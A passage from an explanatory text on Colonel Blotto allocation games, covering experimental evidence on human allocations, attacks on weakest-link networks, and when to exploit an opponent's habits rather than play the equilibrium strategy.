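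The best reply to an opponent who slightly overloads the marked box is to send slightly less there than in equilibrium, but participants sent more. Their allocations would have made sense only if they expected opponents to put more than 80% of their budget in that box, which almost nobody did. They may simply have enjoyed winning it.

According to the paper, exploiting this habit with a best reply to opponents' actual allocations would have earned less than 1% more than playing the equilibrium allocation. Small errors lose little under the lottery rule, but a single extra unit can win a whole site when the larger force always wins.

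The sites people favour depend on the layout. In the eight-box experiment, the stronger players sent about 26 tokens to each of the first four boxes and 24 to each of the last four, whereas Arad and Rubinstein's participants favoured the middle. A modeller therefore needs data from a similar setting before assuming that players will favour particular sites.

Sending extra force to a valuable site can be right when a player needs a majority of the total value, because the equilibrium share of forces for a large site can then exceed the site's share of the value. In *Majoritarian Blotto contests with asymmetric battlefields*, Montero and colleagues found that participants sent the large site more than a proportional share when the values differed most. As predicted, participants also often spread their forces over more sites than they needed to win.

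### Attacks on a defender who must hold every site

When the defender must hold every site and the larger force wins each site, theory predicts that the attacker will choose one target at random. In *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, attackers did so more than 80% of the time. Under the lottery rule, theory predicts that attackers will spread their forces evenly, but they attacked a single random target almost 45% of the time.

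That mistake helps the defender. In the earlier lottery example, Blue is about twice as likely to hold all four sites when the attacker concentrates on one site as when the attacker spreads its forces evenly.

### Replying to a habit

In the running example with divisible force, suppose Blue has noticed that Red players always send 4 units to site 1 and 4 to another site chosen at random. In equilibrium, Red would send an average of only 2 units to site 1 and leave it empty a third of the time.

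Blue's best reply is to send 4 units each to site 1 and two other sites, leaving the fourth empty. Blue always wins those three sites and wins the empty one two times in three, for an average of 3⅔ sites. Blue can choose the empty site at random from sites 2, 3 and 4, but if Red anticipates this reply, it can still win both site 1 and the empty site by sending (4.4, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2).

| Red's behaviour | Blue's sites with its equilibrium strategy | Blue's sites with the reply to the habit |
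|---|---|---|
| Follows the habit | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| Plays its equilibrium strategy | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Anticipates Blue's reply | 2.67 | 2 |

Blue's equilibrium strategy gains nothing from the habit, because Red's units do equally well wherever Red sends them. With that strategy, Blue gains only if Red makes cruder errors, such as leaving units unused or sending more than 6 to one site.

Blue loses nothing by replying to the habit if Red plays its equilibrium strategy. The danger is that Red may depart from equilibrium to exploit Blue. If Red either follows the habit or anticipates the reply, Blue gains on average as long as Red anticipates it less than 60% of the time. Red also takes a risk, because if Blue foresees Red's split of (4.4, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2), Blue can win all four sites with 8 of its 12 units.

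Blue can limit its risk by using the reply only some of the time. If it uses the reply in a random quarter of its plays and its equilibrium strategy in the rest, it gains 0.25 of a site against the habit and gives up at most 0.17 of its guarantee.

A cap on Red can remove the risk. If Red can send at most 4 units to a site, the reply always wins at least three sites, which is the value of that game to Blue, so Blue can exploit the habit without giving up any of its guarantee. The eight-box and four-box experiments and the two sets of tournaments do not test whether people keep such habits under a cap, because players there could send their whole budget to one site.

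Before exploiting an apparent habit, Blue should check that it is unlikely to be chance. A Red player at equilibrium has only a 1.7% chance of contesting site 1 in all of ten plays. But if Blue looks for any site that Red always contests, the chance of finding one by luck is up to four times as high.

Exploiting predictable play is safest when Blue faces many different opponents who cannot see its earlier plays. A regular opponent can learn how Blue responds, and in the eight-box experiment people became less predictable when they faced the same opponent repeatedly.

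### Is equilibrium a useful guide against people?

The tournament results support the objection that equilibrium is a poor guide to human opponents. In equilibrium, every allocation a player uses should do equally well, but popular entries did much worse than the winners. Arad and Rubinstein expected this, and cite a 2004 article in which Charles Holt and Alvin Roth say that players often depart from equilibrium when they first play a game, even if they later converge to it.

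Equilibrium may also predict too little, since so many allocations can appear in an equilibrium strategy of Arad and Rubinstein's game. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* gets specific predictions by simulating players who adapt over many rounds, and the results are in line with the experimental data.

These are good reasons not to use equilibrium to predict how people will play. They do not affect Blue's guarantee, which holds against every allocation Red could make, however Red chooses it. Blue can therefore use an equilibrium strategy when it has no data on its opponents, and compare the payoff from any proposed departure with the value of the game.

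A player can also do well without following the equilibrium exactly. Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017) ran an experiment in which majority and minority voters divided a fixed budget of votes among several issues. The minority won as often as theory predicts, although participants did not follow the equilibrium strategies. Casella and colleagues explain that participants understood that a minority must concentrate its votes unpredictably, and that this mattered more than the exact numbers.

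The guarantee depends on the game being constant-sum. When the players value sites differently, an equilibrium strategy may do badly against an opponent who departs from equilibrium, as in the earlier example where Blue misjudged which sites Red wanted.
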